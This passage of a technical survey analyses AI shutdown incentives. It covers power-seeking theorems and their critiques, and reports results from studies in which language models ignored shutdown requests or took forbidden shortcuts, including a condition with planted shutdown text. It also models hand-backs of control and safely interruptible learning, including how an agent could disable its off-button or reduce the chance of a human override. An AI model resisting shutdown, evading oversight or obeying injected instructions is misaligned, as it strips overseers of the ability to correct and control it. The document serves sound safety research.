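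The CoinRun agent carried the wrong lesson over from training, but it did not behave as if it had picked a goal at random from all those that fitted its training. The fraction n/(n + 1) is therefore better read as the share of goals that favour staying on if training leaves the matter entirely open than as the chance that a real agent will resist shutdown.

### Agents that already accept shutdown

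*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* examines whether an agent that shuts down would still do so after a small change in its surroundings. One result concerns near-optimal policies for a known reward function. Suppose every policy whose value is within ε of the best reaches an off state in fewer than N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within ε/2 of the best that does not "play dead" reaches an off state in fewer than N + 1 steps on average. Two MDPs are similar if corresponding states have similar rewards and lead to similar futures.

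An agent plays dead by entering a state that closely resembles the off state but that it can leave. Even a tiny change to the MDP can create such a state, and the agent may then never shut down. In practice, an operator who sees an idle machine may not be able to tell whether it is off or only paused.

The condition on average stopping time is also demanding, because an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of never stopping has an infinite average stopping time, so the guarantee does not cover it. For language models, the paper instead uses the probability of shutdown. It represents the model's inputs as points in a space and limits how quickly that probability can fall as the inputs change slightly.

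This stability result covers only small changes, whereas Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has left its training states entirely, so the two results are compatible. The stability result also does not guarantee prompt obedience, because an agent that ignores a shutdown command for a time still meets the definition if it eventually shuts down.

### Does counting predict behaviour?

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also by Thorstad, disputes the use of these theorems in arguments that AI will disempower humanity. One objection, which the paper calls premise shifting, is that Turner and colleagues set out to explain why agents would seek power over people but prove a result about avoiding shutdown. An agent might avoid shutdown without seeking power over people, for example in order to save whales. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals,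 which an agent can have without harming anyone.

This seems right as an objection to the wider argument, and the conjecture about resources does not answer it. But the result about shutdown still stands, and it is relevant to a common reply to worries about AI, that people could simply switch off a misbehaving system.

The objection from threat durability uses the counting argument's own reasoning against it. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. If the hospital robot could settle in any of nine Dreamland states or in one of the three wards, the best state would be in Dreamland in three quarters of cases. Designers could then make most agents harmless by adding more sheep-counting states. If that seems absurd because these states are all much alike, the number of states is a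 poor guide to what an agent will value. This would apply equally to the states that make staying on look attractive.

A defender could accept the first option, but an agent in Dreamland is still running, and its designers would have to ensure that it cannot leave. A better reply avoids counting. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, compares the sets of outcomes, and of probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If a surviving agent could get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, its options include all those of the dead agent and usually more. An agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely to choose survival than death. The options in Dreamland don't include all those in the wards, or vice versa, so the argument gives no reason to expect a preference between them.

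Tarsney's argument has two limits. It assumes that doing nothing has the same result as being off, which is false if the agent's reward depends on the off state itself. Tarsney also notes that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so often neither option keeps open everything the other does. In such cases, an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals may be unable to predict its choice.

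The most serious objection is that permutations are "motivationally inert": an agent acts on its own reward function, not on permuted versions of it. In the critique's example, the off state is worth 3, two states in the left-hand room are worth 2 each and two in the right-hand room are worth 1 each. This agent shuts itself down, even though many permutations of its rewards would have kept it running. Those permutations would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them as its reward function, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

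Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this, noting that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Counting permutations can still be a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals, which is how Tarsney uses the same symmetry. It becomes less useful as more is known about how the agent was trained. Krakovna and Kramar try to account for training, but they assume that all goals compatible with it are equally likely. Researchers therefore have to rely largely on observation to determine whether trained systems accept shutdown.

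### How language models respond to shutdown requests

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) asked thirteen language models to solve a series of maths problems. According to Thorstad, they told each model partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger its shutdown, and counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

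Those models had a task to finish and, at first, no instruction to put shutdown ahead of it. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how or why to shut down. Much of the original effect may therefore have come from ambiguity about what the models should do.

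In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to reduce this ambiguity by giving agents realistic office and computing tasks with an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually against the rules. Some shortcuts involved interfering with a shutdown, and others involved taking money or computing time. Across ten models, agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. This figure covers all the kinds of shortcut, so it is not a rate of shutdown resistance. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the 86 runs. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, whereas telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect.

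In *ShutdownMod*, the largest of these tests, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a shutdown request into a recorded piece of work and observed how the agent replied. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: software repairs, command-line tasks and conversations with real developers. Six versions of the request and ten points of interruption brought the total to 63,000 trials. Agents could check whether the request carried a trusted operator's signature.

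Overall, agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on developer conversations. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which agents had no means of checking the request, and another in which stopping was the mistake, because the request came from text planted in the task data. On the command-line tasks, the results were:

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
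|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that readily obeys its operator may also obey a stranger if it can't check who sent a request. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests but complied every time on the same tasks when it could check the signature. A high refusal rate can therefore reflect caution about who sent the request.

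In the developer conversations, about 61% of the non-compliant replies came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender does not explain every case. Across the three collections, between 12% and 26% of non-compliant replies gave the task's priority as the reason, which resembles the motive for PREVENT in the running example. But Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour.

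These rates, however high or low, could not confirm or refute the theorem of Turner and colleagues, which concerns the share of reward functions whose optimal policies avoid shutdown. Nobody knows which reward function, if any, a language model's behaviour maximises, and its policy is unlikely to be optimal for one. The seven commercial models also do not represent a random sample of reward functions from an orbit, because developers train their models to follow instructions.

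The tests also measure a different choice from the one in the running example, where the agent can resist only before a press. In *ShutdownMod*, the request has already arrived and the agent decides whether to obey. An agent could pass every such test and still interfere with its button beforehand, or leave the button alone and then ignore the request. To test Krakovna and Kramar's assumption about trained agents, researchers would need to train many agents on the same tasks, place them in a new environment with an off state, and compare the share that avoid that state with n/(n + 1).

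## Temporary hand-back of control

When a nurse takes the controls of the hospital robot and hands them back ten minutes later, the robot loses ten minutes of its own work and then carries on. An off state cannot represent this return, so the modeller has to record in the state who chooses the next action and specify in the transition probabilities how control returns to the robot.

### Recording who is in control

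The controller variable c takes the value "agent", "human" or "nobody". The full state is the pair (s, c), where s describes everything else in the world.

Under agent control, the agent picks an action a, the world moves to s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), and the human takes over before the next step with a probability p that may depend on a. Under human control, the human's policy π_H picks the action, and nothing the agent selects has any effect. After each such step, control returns to the agent with the return probability ρ and stays with the human with probability 1 − ρ. This gives two Bellman equations:

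V(s, agent) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) ((1 − p) V(s′, agent) + p V(s′, human)) ]

V(s, human) = Σ π_H(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) (ρ V(s′, agent) + (1 − ρ) V(s′, human)) ]

The outer sum in the second equation runs over the human's possible actions and the inner sums run over next states. The second equation has no maximum because the agent has nothing to choose. During a pause, nobody is in control, so a fixed idle action replaces the human's policy.

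When ρ = 0, the term for agent control drops out of the second equation, and the agent never acts again. If each later step brings the same reward r, the value is r/(1 − γ), the same as for an off state with that reward. The case ρ = 0 therefore covers permanent shutdown, as well as permanent takeover by a human, in which the world keeps changing but the agent no longer influences it.

### The running example with a hand-back

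Let the button in the running example hand control to a human instead of shutting the agent down. Nobody earns anything during the hand-back. Once control returns, no second interruption follows, so the agent works forever and that work is worth 10. If W is the value at the start of the hand-back, then

W = 0.9 × [10ρ + (1 − ρ)W], which gives W = 9ρ / (0.1 + 0.9ρ)

The prevention condition from the shutdown case still applies, with W in place of the value of the off state. The agent will give up as much as 0.45 × (10 − W) in value to stop the button from working.

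| Return probability ρ | Average length of hand-back | Value W | Most the agent would pay to prevent it | Value of LEAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 step | 9 | 0.45 | 9.55 |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 8.18 | 0.82 | 9.18 |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 4.74 | 2.37 | 7.63 |
| 0 | forever | 0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

PREVENT is still worth 9 for every ρ, so the agent leaves its button enabled when ρ is 0.5 and disables it when ρ is 0.1. Its choice changes at ρ ≈ 0.39, where a hand-back lasts about two and a half steps on average.

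Patience matters much less for a hand-back than for shutdown. With discount factor γ and return probability ρ, the agent loses an expected 1/(1 − γ + γρ) discounted steps during a hand-back. As γ approaches 1, this loss rises only to 1/ρ, whereas the loss from shutdown grows without limit. An agent with γ = 0.99 would accept a loss of up to 49.5 to prevent an even chance of shutdown, but no more than 0.98 to prevent an even chance of a hand-back with ρ = 0.5. At that return probability, no discount factor below 1 makes it worth giving up a step of work to disable the button.

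This depends heavily on the assumption that the interruption happens only once. If the human may take over with probability p after every step of the agent's work, an agent with γ = 0.9 that never touches the button can expect

10 / (1 + 0.9p / (0.1 + 0.9ρ))

With ρ = 0.5, this falls below the value of 9 for PREVENT once p exceeds about 6.8%. The corresponding threshold for shutdown is 1.2%, so the agent tolerates more interruptions when they are temporary, but not many more. A patient agent again has a stronger motive to prevent interruptions. In the long run it is in control for only a fraction ρ/(p + ρ) of the time, and spending one step on PREVENT would give it control for the remaining time as well.

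### When the human earns more than the agent

The human may do useful work during the hand-back. If the human earns r_H a step and the agent's objective counts that reward, the value at the start becomes

W = (r_H + 9ρ) / (0.1 + 0.9ρ)

When r_H = 1, the human does as well as the agent, W is 10 for every ρ, and the agent has no reason to give anything up to keep control. When r_H is above 1, the agent gains from a hand-back, and gains more from a longer one. For r_H = 2 and ρ = 0.5, LEAVE is worth 10.82 and PRESS 10.64, so the agent works and accepts whatever happens. For r_H = 2 and ρ = 0.1, PRESS is worth 13.74 and LEAVE 12.37, so the agent gives up a step of work to make the human take over.

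The agent leaves the button alone if W is between about 7.78 and 12.22. With ρ = 0.5, any r_H between −0.22 and 2.22 meets this condition. The range narrows to between 0.58 and 1.42 with ρ = 0.1, and to between 0.78 and 1.22 with ρ = 0, which is the range already found for the off reward. A designer who can keep hand-backs short therefore needs a much less accurate estimate of how well the human will do.

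The state in which the human leaves the robot also matters. Suppose the nurse earns nothing while in control but leaves the robot where it can earn 2 per step afterwards. With ρ = 0.5, W rises to 16.36 and the robot would cause the hand-back. If she leaves it where it can earn only 0.5 per step, W is 4.09 and the robot would disable the button.

The designer chooses whether the agent's objective includes the rewards from the human's actions. If it includes only the rewards from the agent's own actions, r_H is in effect set to 0, and the agent may give up some reward to prevent a hand-back even if the human would do the job twice as well.

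### Hand-backs of random length as options

Options are a standard way to treat a stretch of behaviour as one long action in reinforcement learning. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option by a set of states in which it can start, a policy that picks the actions while it runs, and a probability β(s) of ending on arrival in state s.

A hand-back fits this definition. It can start in any state where the human may take over, its policy is the human's policy, and β is the return probability ρ, which may now vary from state to state. For example, a nurse is more likely to return the controls in an empty corridor than in a crowded ward.

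*When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) describes the usual "call-and-return" scheme for agents that use options, in which a high-level policy picks an option, lets it run to its end and then picks another. The time between decisions is random, so this is a semi-Markov decision process. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) cites the theorem from the 1999 paper that this holds for any MDP and any set of options, provided the agent chooses only among those options and runs each to its end. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), an option lasts at least one step and also stops if the whole run ends, which would cover an operator who scraps the robot while the nurse is driving it.

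The practical benefit is that the modeller can replace the whole hand-back with a single step that has its own reward and its own discount. *The Termination Critic* (2019) gives the general equations. If ρ is the same in every state, the discount D satisfies

D = γρ + γ(1 − ρ)D, so D = γρ / (1 − γ + γρ)

For γ = 0.9, D is 0.82 with ρ = 0.5 and 0.47 with ρ = 0.1. Multiplying D by the 10 that follows the hand-back gives 8.18 and 4.74 again. The human's reward is a separate term, r_H/(1 − γ + γρ).

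Hand-backs with the same average length can differ in value. One that always lasts ten steps has a discount of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, so it is worth 3.49 at the start, compared with 4.74 for one of random length that averages ten steps. The random one is worth more because, with discounting, the gain from hand-backs that end almost at once outweighs the loss from long ones. The agent would therefore give up as much as 2.93 in value to prevent the fixed hand-back and 2.37 to prevent the random one.

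*The Termination Critic* also makes the common assumption that an option can reach a state where it may end from any other state. Permanent shutdown (ρ = 0) violates this assumption. The discount D is then 0, and the agent never faces another decision.

In the options framework, the agent decides when an option begins, so the framework suits an agent that chooses to defer better than one whose operator takes control.

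### Agents that choose when to defer

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) examines voluntary deferral in a system that ran in a research group's office for more than six months. Each researcher had a software assistant, named Friday, that rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations and ordered lunch. If a user seemed likely to be late for a meeting, Friday could either decide alone whether to postpone it or ask the user. Friday might be wrong about where the user was. Asking would settle this, but the user might not answer while colleagues waited.

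Earlier systems typically made this choice once, by either acting or handing over the decision and waiting. When Scerri and colleagues tried this, it failed badly, because a single unanswered question could hold up a whole team. They replaced it with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of moves. In the strategy ADH, the agent first tries to make the decision itself (A). If it cannot decide in time, it changes the arrangements to gain time (D), for example by telling the others that the meeting will start late, and then passes the decision to the user (H). The sequence stops as soon as someone decides.

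The agent uses an MDP to select the strategy, weighing the quality of each party's decisions against the costs of interrupting the user, delaying the team and changing its plans. Planning ahead matters because one long postponement may have a lower total cost than several short ones with repeated requests in between. In experiments, raising the cost of transferring control led the agent to make more decisions itself. The agent deferred most when the cost of changing plans was in a middle range, and acted more independently when that cost was very low or very high.

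Friday could also take a decision back if the user did not reply. In the model with a controller variable, the agent has no influence over ρ, whereas an agent that can reclaim control in effect sets ρ itself. If the agent in the running example could always end the hand-back after one step, it would lose only 1 by being interrupted and would accept a loss of at most 0.45 to prevent it. This weakens the agent's incentive to resist interruption, but the human then has control only for as long as the agent allows. That is reasonable for a lunch order, but it would be a poor arrangement if the human were silent because she was still working out what had gone wrong. Some users of the office system wanted firmer control, and Scerri and colleagues added constraints that let users forbid certain actions or require Friday to hand over particular decisions.

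*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2023) describes a robot that chooses a controller once, at the start of each task. A demonstration takes c_d of human time, and a failed task takes c_f, the time someone needs to rescue the robot. If the human always succeeds, the robot should ask for help when its chance of failing alone exceeds c_d/c_f. For example, if a demonstration takes one minute and a rescue takes five, it should ask when that chance exceeds 20%. The robot has to estimate this chance, and it lowers the estimate where it has little experience so that it attempts more tasks itself. It also learns from the demonstrations, so it needs fewer over time. The method reduced total human time in two simulated tasks and one with a real robot.

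An operator may not be ready to help when asked. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* includes the operator's attention in the model's state. In its example, a robot arm puts a small object in a box with a success rate of 85% under its own control and 95% under the operator's. For large objects, the rates are 50% and 75%. The operator can take over only when paying attention, which the controller can request, though this takes some human effort. An agent with an interest in staying in control could therefore avoid a hand-back just by never making the request.

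### Costs of changing controller

Each change of controller takes effort, since a driver who suddenly has to take the wheel needs time to see what is going on. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, include this effort in a model with a fixed number of steps. At each step, a switching policy looks at the current state and at who was in control last, and picks the next controller. That controller then picks the action. The total cost adds up three amounts at each step:

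- the cost of the action in that state;
- the cost of giving control to that controller, such as the human's workload;
- the cost of switching, if the controller has changed.

The state must record the previous controller because each change of controller carries a penalty. Without this penalty, the best choice of controller would depend only on the present situation. Suppose that in a crowded ward a nurse gains 0.2 more reward per step than the robot, and each change of controller subtracts 0.3. A two-step hand-back gains 0.4 but loses 0.6 to the two changes, so the robot should keep driving. A five-step hand-back gains 1 and loses the same 0.6, so it is worth making.

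Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues split each step into two layers. In the first, the chosen controller picks an action with probabilities given by its policy, and an intermediate state records that action. In the second, the action leads to the next state of the world. An ordinary MDP could merge the layers, but keeping them apart lets a learning program estimate people's habits separately from the physics of the road. The program takes the most favourable estimates of both that fit its data, computes the best switching policy for them, and updates the estimates as more data arrive. Its regret, meaning how much worse it does in total than the best switching policy, grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

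For a single team, this guarantee is no better than that of a general-purpose algorithm and may be worse. The advantage comes when several teams work in similar surroundings, because they can pool what they learn about the surroundings while the program keeps separate estimates for each driver.

In this model, the switching policy, rather than the human or the machine, determines who is in control. The human can neither insist on taking over nor refuse to.

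### Overrides that may fail

*Flip-Team* and *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* model a human override that can fail. While the machine is in control, the human can try to take over. The attempt always succeeds if the machine requests a handoff at the same moment, and otherwise succeeds with probability q.

*Flip-Team* treats q as the chance that an attempted override succeeds, which a slow interface could lower below 1. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* treats q as the human's tendency to use the override, which depends on attention and trust. The equations are the same, but an engineer would raise q by repairing the controls under the first interpretation and by alerting the operator under the second.

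Human and machine share one cost function, so the model is equivalent to an MDP with several decision-makers. Here Δ is the future cost with the machine in control minus the future cost with the human in control, c_H is the cost to the human of trying to take over, and c_A is the cost to the machine of requesting a handoff. An attempt by the human alone succeeds with probability q and saves qΔ on average, so it is worthwhile when Δ exceeds c_H/q. Adding a request from the machine raises the probability of success to 1, which is worthwhile when Δ also exceeds c_A/(1 − q).

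With c_H = 1, c_A = 4.5 and q = 0.5, the machine keeps control when Δ is below 2, the human overrides it when Δ is between 2 and 9, and the two arrange a handoff when Δ is above 9. If q falls to 0.25, the machine keeps control up to Δ = 4. A distracted operator or a slow interface therefore delays intervention, even though both parties want the same outcome.

Both papers describe leaving the machine in control as optimal whenever Δ is below c_H/q, but that condition covers only the case where the human acts alone. With q = 0.1, the machine would stay in control up to Δ = 10, even though at Δ = 8 an arranged handoff would save 8 at a cost of 5.5. A handoff is better than doing nothing whenever Δ exceeds its cost, c_H + c_A.

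In a test on holding a quadrotor at a set altitude, switching by these rules gave a lower cost than leaving either party in control throughout. The value of q has not yet been calibrated to the behaviour of real operators. The model also includes no action that lets the machine lower q, and a machine with the shared cost function would have no incentive to do so. An agent with its own rewards might have one, since lowering q would have much the same effect as PREVENT.

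### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game, a one-shot model of a robot that can defer to a human, to many steps. At each step, the agent and the human each decide how much oversight there will be.

The model starts with an already trained agent whose policy stays fixed. At each step, this policy proposes an action, and a control layer on top of it chooses either to "play" (go ahead with the action) or to "ask". The human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or to "oversee".

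| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | the proposed action goes ahead | the proposed action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | the proposed action goes ahead | the human keeps the action, replaces it or shuts the system down |

Shutdown leads to an absorbing off state. The human can reach it only if the agent has asked, because nobody can override "play". Overman and Bayati chose this to represent settings where forced intervention would be too expensive or impossible and safety depends on the agent submitting to oversight voluntarily. The game can therefore help explain why an agent would ask, but it offers no protection against an agent that doesn't.

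#### When more autonomy does not harm the human

The first theorem requires the game to be a Markov potential game. In such a game, a single function Φ of both players' policies tracks everyone's incentives: if one player changes policy, the resulting change in that player's own value equals the change in Φ. Each player's value is then Φ plus a remainder that depends only on what the other player does:

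V_agent = Φ + U_agent(human's policy)

V_human = Φ + U_human(agent's policy)

Overman and Bayati add the ask-burden assumption, under which U_human does not fall when the agent switches from ask to play in some state. Roughly, the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. By Theorem 1, if such a switch does not make the agent worse off, it does not make the human worse off either. The agent's remainder does not depend on its own policy, so if the agent's value does not fall, neither does Φ. The human's value changes by the change in Φ plus the change in U_human, and neither change is negative.

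The conditions hold automatically if both players have the same reward, since their values are then identical and the theorem is almost trivial. Overman and Bayati also give a version without identical rewards, in which the human can correct the agent only by shutting it down, which is worth 0 to both. Let V_A and V_H be the values that the agent and the human place on letting the proposed action go ahead, and let x be the probability that the human oversees. By playing instead of asking, the agent gains x × V_A, and the human gains x × V_H plus the saved cost of answering. For example, if V_A is 10 and x is 0.5, the agent gains 5 by playing, so it never asks.

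That is harmless if the human wants the agent to continue. Overman and Bayati assume this by requiring V_H to be at least V_A. The theorem therefore does not cover the case that motivates most work on shutdown, in which the agent would gain from running and the human would lose.

The potential condition is stricter than this inequality. Suppose the players start at play and trust and change one at a time: the agent switches to ask, the human switches to oversee, the agent returns to play, and the human returns to trust. Because they end where they began, the changes in Φ must sum to zero, and so must the mover's payoff changes across the four steps. For a single decision, those payoff changes are 0, −V_H, +V_A and 0, which sum to zero only if V_A equals V_H. The version with shutdown therefore needs the two players to agree on the value of continuing, at least in this simple case.

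Approximate agreement gives a weaker guarantee. If each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, a change in play that benefits the agent can lower the human's expected discounted return by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1, the bound is 4 for γ = 0.9 and 40 for γ = 0.99, so small disagreements can add up to a large loss over a long horizon.

#### Safety with as little oversight as possible

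The other two theorems concern players who share a reward made up only of penalties for unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. This shared reward does not include the agent's original task reward, so a designer can use it without knowing the task reward.

Theorem 2 concerns pairs of policies under which no unsafe action ever occurs. If any such pair exists, the one with the lowest oversight cost is an equilibrium among them, meaning that neither player can reduce the cost alone without making an unsafe action possible. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because both players have the same cost to minimise and no other safe pair has a lower one.

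Without the restriction to safe policies, the game can also have a dangerous equilibrium. Suppose the agent plays and the human trusts in a state where the proposed action is unsafe. Overseeing would make the human worse off without changing the outcome, since the agent has not asked. Asking would likewise only make the agent worse off, since the human is not overseeing, so neither has a reason to switch alone. Overman and Bayati rely on a known result that players who learn independently in a potential game converge to an equilibrium, but this result does not establish that they will converge to the safe one.

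The size of the penalties makes the safe outcome likely in practice. If the penalty is 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 for asking, asking is the better choice when the human oversees with a probability above 0.1/50, or 0.2%. If the players start by choosing more or less at random, the human oversees far more often than that.

Theorem 3 shows that if each human correction lowers value by at most ε, measured by what the original policy would go on to earn, the total loss on the original task is at most ε/(1 − γ). Overman and Bayati note that when the correction is a shutdown, the bound applies only if shutting down is nearly optimal. In the running example, the agent's work is worth 10 and the off state 0, so ε would have to be 10 and the bound would be 100, ten times the most the agent could earn.

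#### Experiments in a grid and with language models

In the first experiment, an agent learned to cross a grid of 10 by 12 squares along dirt paths to a goal. Overman and Bayati then placed lava at three points on those paths, and the agent's fixed policy led through all three. The simulated human could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal. When overseeing, it chose a random safe move.

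The control layer and the simulated human learned independently from the shared penalties. Within 2,500 rounds of training, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero, and the players' intervention rate fell from about 50% to 28.2%. They asked and oversaw near the lava and left the policy alone elsewhere. The agent still reached the goal, although it needed several corrections to get round the obstacles. When Overman and Bayati gave the players different penalties for asking and overseeing, the players settled on different intervention rates but still reached zero violations.

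The second experiment used 144 office and household tasks in which a vague instruction creates a risk, such as giving the wrong guests access to a smart lock. A language model converted each task into a small MDP with safe and risky steps. One copy of a 30-billion-parameter model then learned to act as the agent, and another as the human. On 30 tasks not used in training, the average reward rose from about −20 to 8.4 over ten training runs.

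| | Agent asked | "Human" oversaw |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The step descriptions had no risk labels, so the models had to recognise danger from the content of the task. They did not have to work out how to avoid it, because the setup made a risky step safe whenever one model asked and the other oversaw. A real supervisor has to notice what is wrong with a proposed action and find a better one. Overman and Bayati leave tests with human overseers to future work, and a person who has to answer hundreds of requests may not oversee 99.8% of the risky ones.

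## Learning while being interrupted

In the models so far, the agent knew the transition probabilities and could solve the Bellman equation directly. A reinforcement learning agent usually starts without these probabilities and improves its estimates from experience. If an operator interrupts the agent during training, that experience includes the interruptions, and the agent may learn to avoid them.

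*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses a warehouse robot to show how interruptions can change what an agent learns, even when the reward function is right for the task. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, because the carrying matters more. But it rains half the time, and a human then has to switch the robot off and bring it in, so the robot gets no reward. Carrying now yields only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort.

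### The interruption operator

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy and not as an event in the world. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- an initiation function I(h), which gives the probability that the history h calls for an interruption, for example because an operator has sent a signal or the robot is at the edge of a cliff;
- an interruption policy π_INT, which picks the actions during the interruption;
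- a number θ between 0 and 1, which caps the probability that the interruption takes effect and may change from step to step.

The interruption operator combines these with the agent's own policy π, called the base policy:

INT_θ(π)(a | h) = θ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a | h)

θ is not the chance that someone presses the button. It is part of the agent's design and gives the chance that the agent obeys after a press. It starts below 1 because an agent that always obeyed might never find out what its other actions lead to, and it then rises towards 1. Unlike the controller variable used to model a hand-back, none of this appears in the state or the transition probabilities.

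A base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence of θ rising to 1 for which

V*(h) − Vπ(h) → 0

with probability 1 as time goes on. Here h is the history that the interrupted agent has actually produced. V* is the value of the best policy from that point if no more interruptions occur, and Vπ is the value of the base policy under the same assumption. In other words, the agent must learn what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, even though interruptions continue throughout its training. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the average gap shrinks to zero.

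An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives can fail this test. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a two-state example in which γ = 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to the second for a reward of 1. In the second state, it earns 1 per step unless an interruption forces it back to the first for no reward. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If θ is at least 0.5, moving is worth at most 1.75, so the agent stays in the first state, where nobody can interrupt it.

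### One interrupted step in Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, they move the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)
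- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next

To compare them, suppose a press in the running example interrupts the agent instead of shutting it down. After LEAVE, the agent can WORK for a reward of 1 or WAIT for 0 at each later step, but half the time an interruption makes it WAIT. After PREVENT, no interruption can occur. The agent goes through the example many times.

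If training began without interruptions, both algorithms will have learned that WORK is worth 10, WAIT 9, LEAVE 10 and PREVENT 9. Now the operator starts interrupting. The agent takes LEAVE, earns 1, and then has to wait. With α = 0.1, the updates are:

| Algorithm | Target for LEAVE | New estimate for LEAVE |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 10 |
| Sarsa | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9.1 = 9.91 |

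The Q-learning target uses the value of the best action in the next state, whatever the agent does there, so the forced wait does not affect it. The next update is for WAIT, and its target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which equals the current estimate. The Sarsa target uses the value of the forced wait, so the estimate for LEAVE falls.

A single interruption lowers Sarsa's estimate by only 0.09, but repeated interruptions also lower the estimates for WORK and WAIT, on which LEAVE depends. With a working button, the average value V of a later step converges to the solution of V = 0.5 + 0.9V, which is 5, so LEAVE is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The Sarsa agent therefore disables the button, which is worth 9, while the Q-learning agent still values LEAVE at 10 and leaves the button alone. An even chance of shutdown also gives 5.5, because losing half of all later work reduces the average return by as much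 as an even chance of losing all of it.

Sarsa's estimate is the accurate one, because an agent that leaves its button alone earns 5.5. The Q-learning agent still estimates 10, and this overestimate keeps it from touching the button.

Orseau and Armstrong fix this with Safe Sarsa, which changes only one term, drawing a′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the executed action. In the example, that policy would pick WORK, apart from occasional exploration, and the target would be 10 again. They prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa does not meet even the weaker definition.

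### Enough freedom to explore

These proofs require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, even though interruptions keep overriding it, while its rate of random exploration ε falls to zero. Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules that achieve this, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1:

- ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n, where n counts the agent's visits to the state;
- ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t, where t is the time step.

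Under the visit-based schedule, the chance that the agent is not interrupted and explores on its nth visit is at least cc′/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent never stops exploring. If θ rose faster, as 1 − c′/n, the corresponding sum would be finite under constant interruption, and the agent might stop trying some actions before it had learned their value.

The drawback is that the agent sometimes ignores interruptions. With c′ = 1, it ignores an interruption with probability 1/10 on its hundredth visit to a state and 1/100 on its ten-thousandth. Under the time-based schedule, the probability is still about 7% after a million steps. The agent disobeys most often early in training, when it has learned least and an operator may most need to stop it. However, the schedules are designed to allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. In the running example,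 interruptions leave the agent free half the time, so it could obey all of them and still explore.

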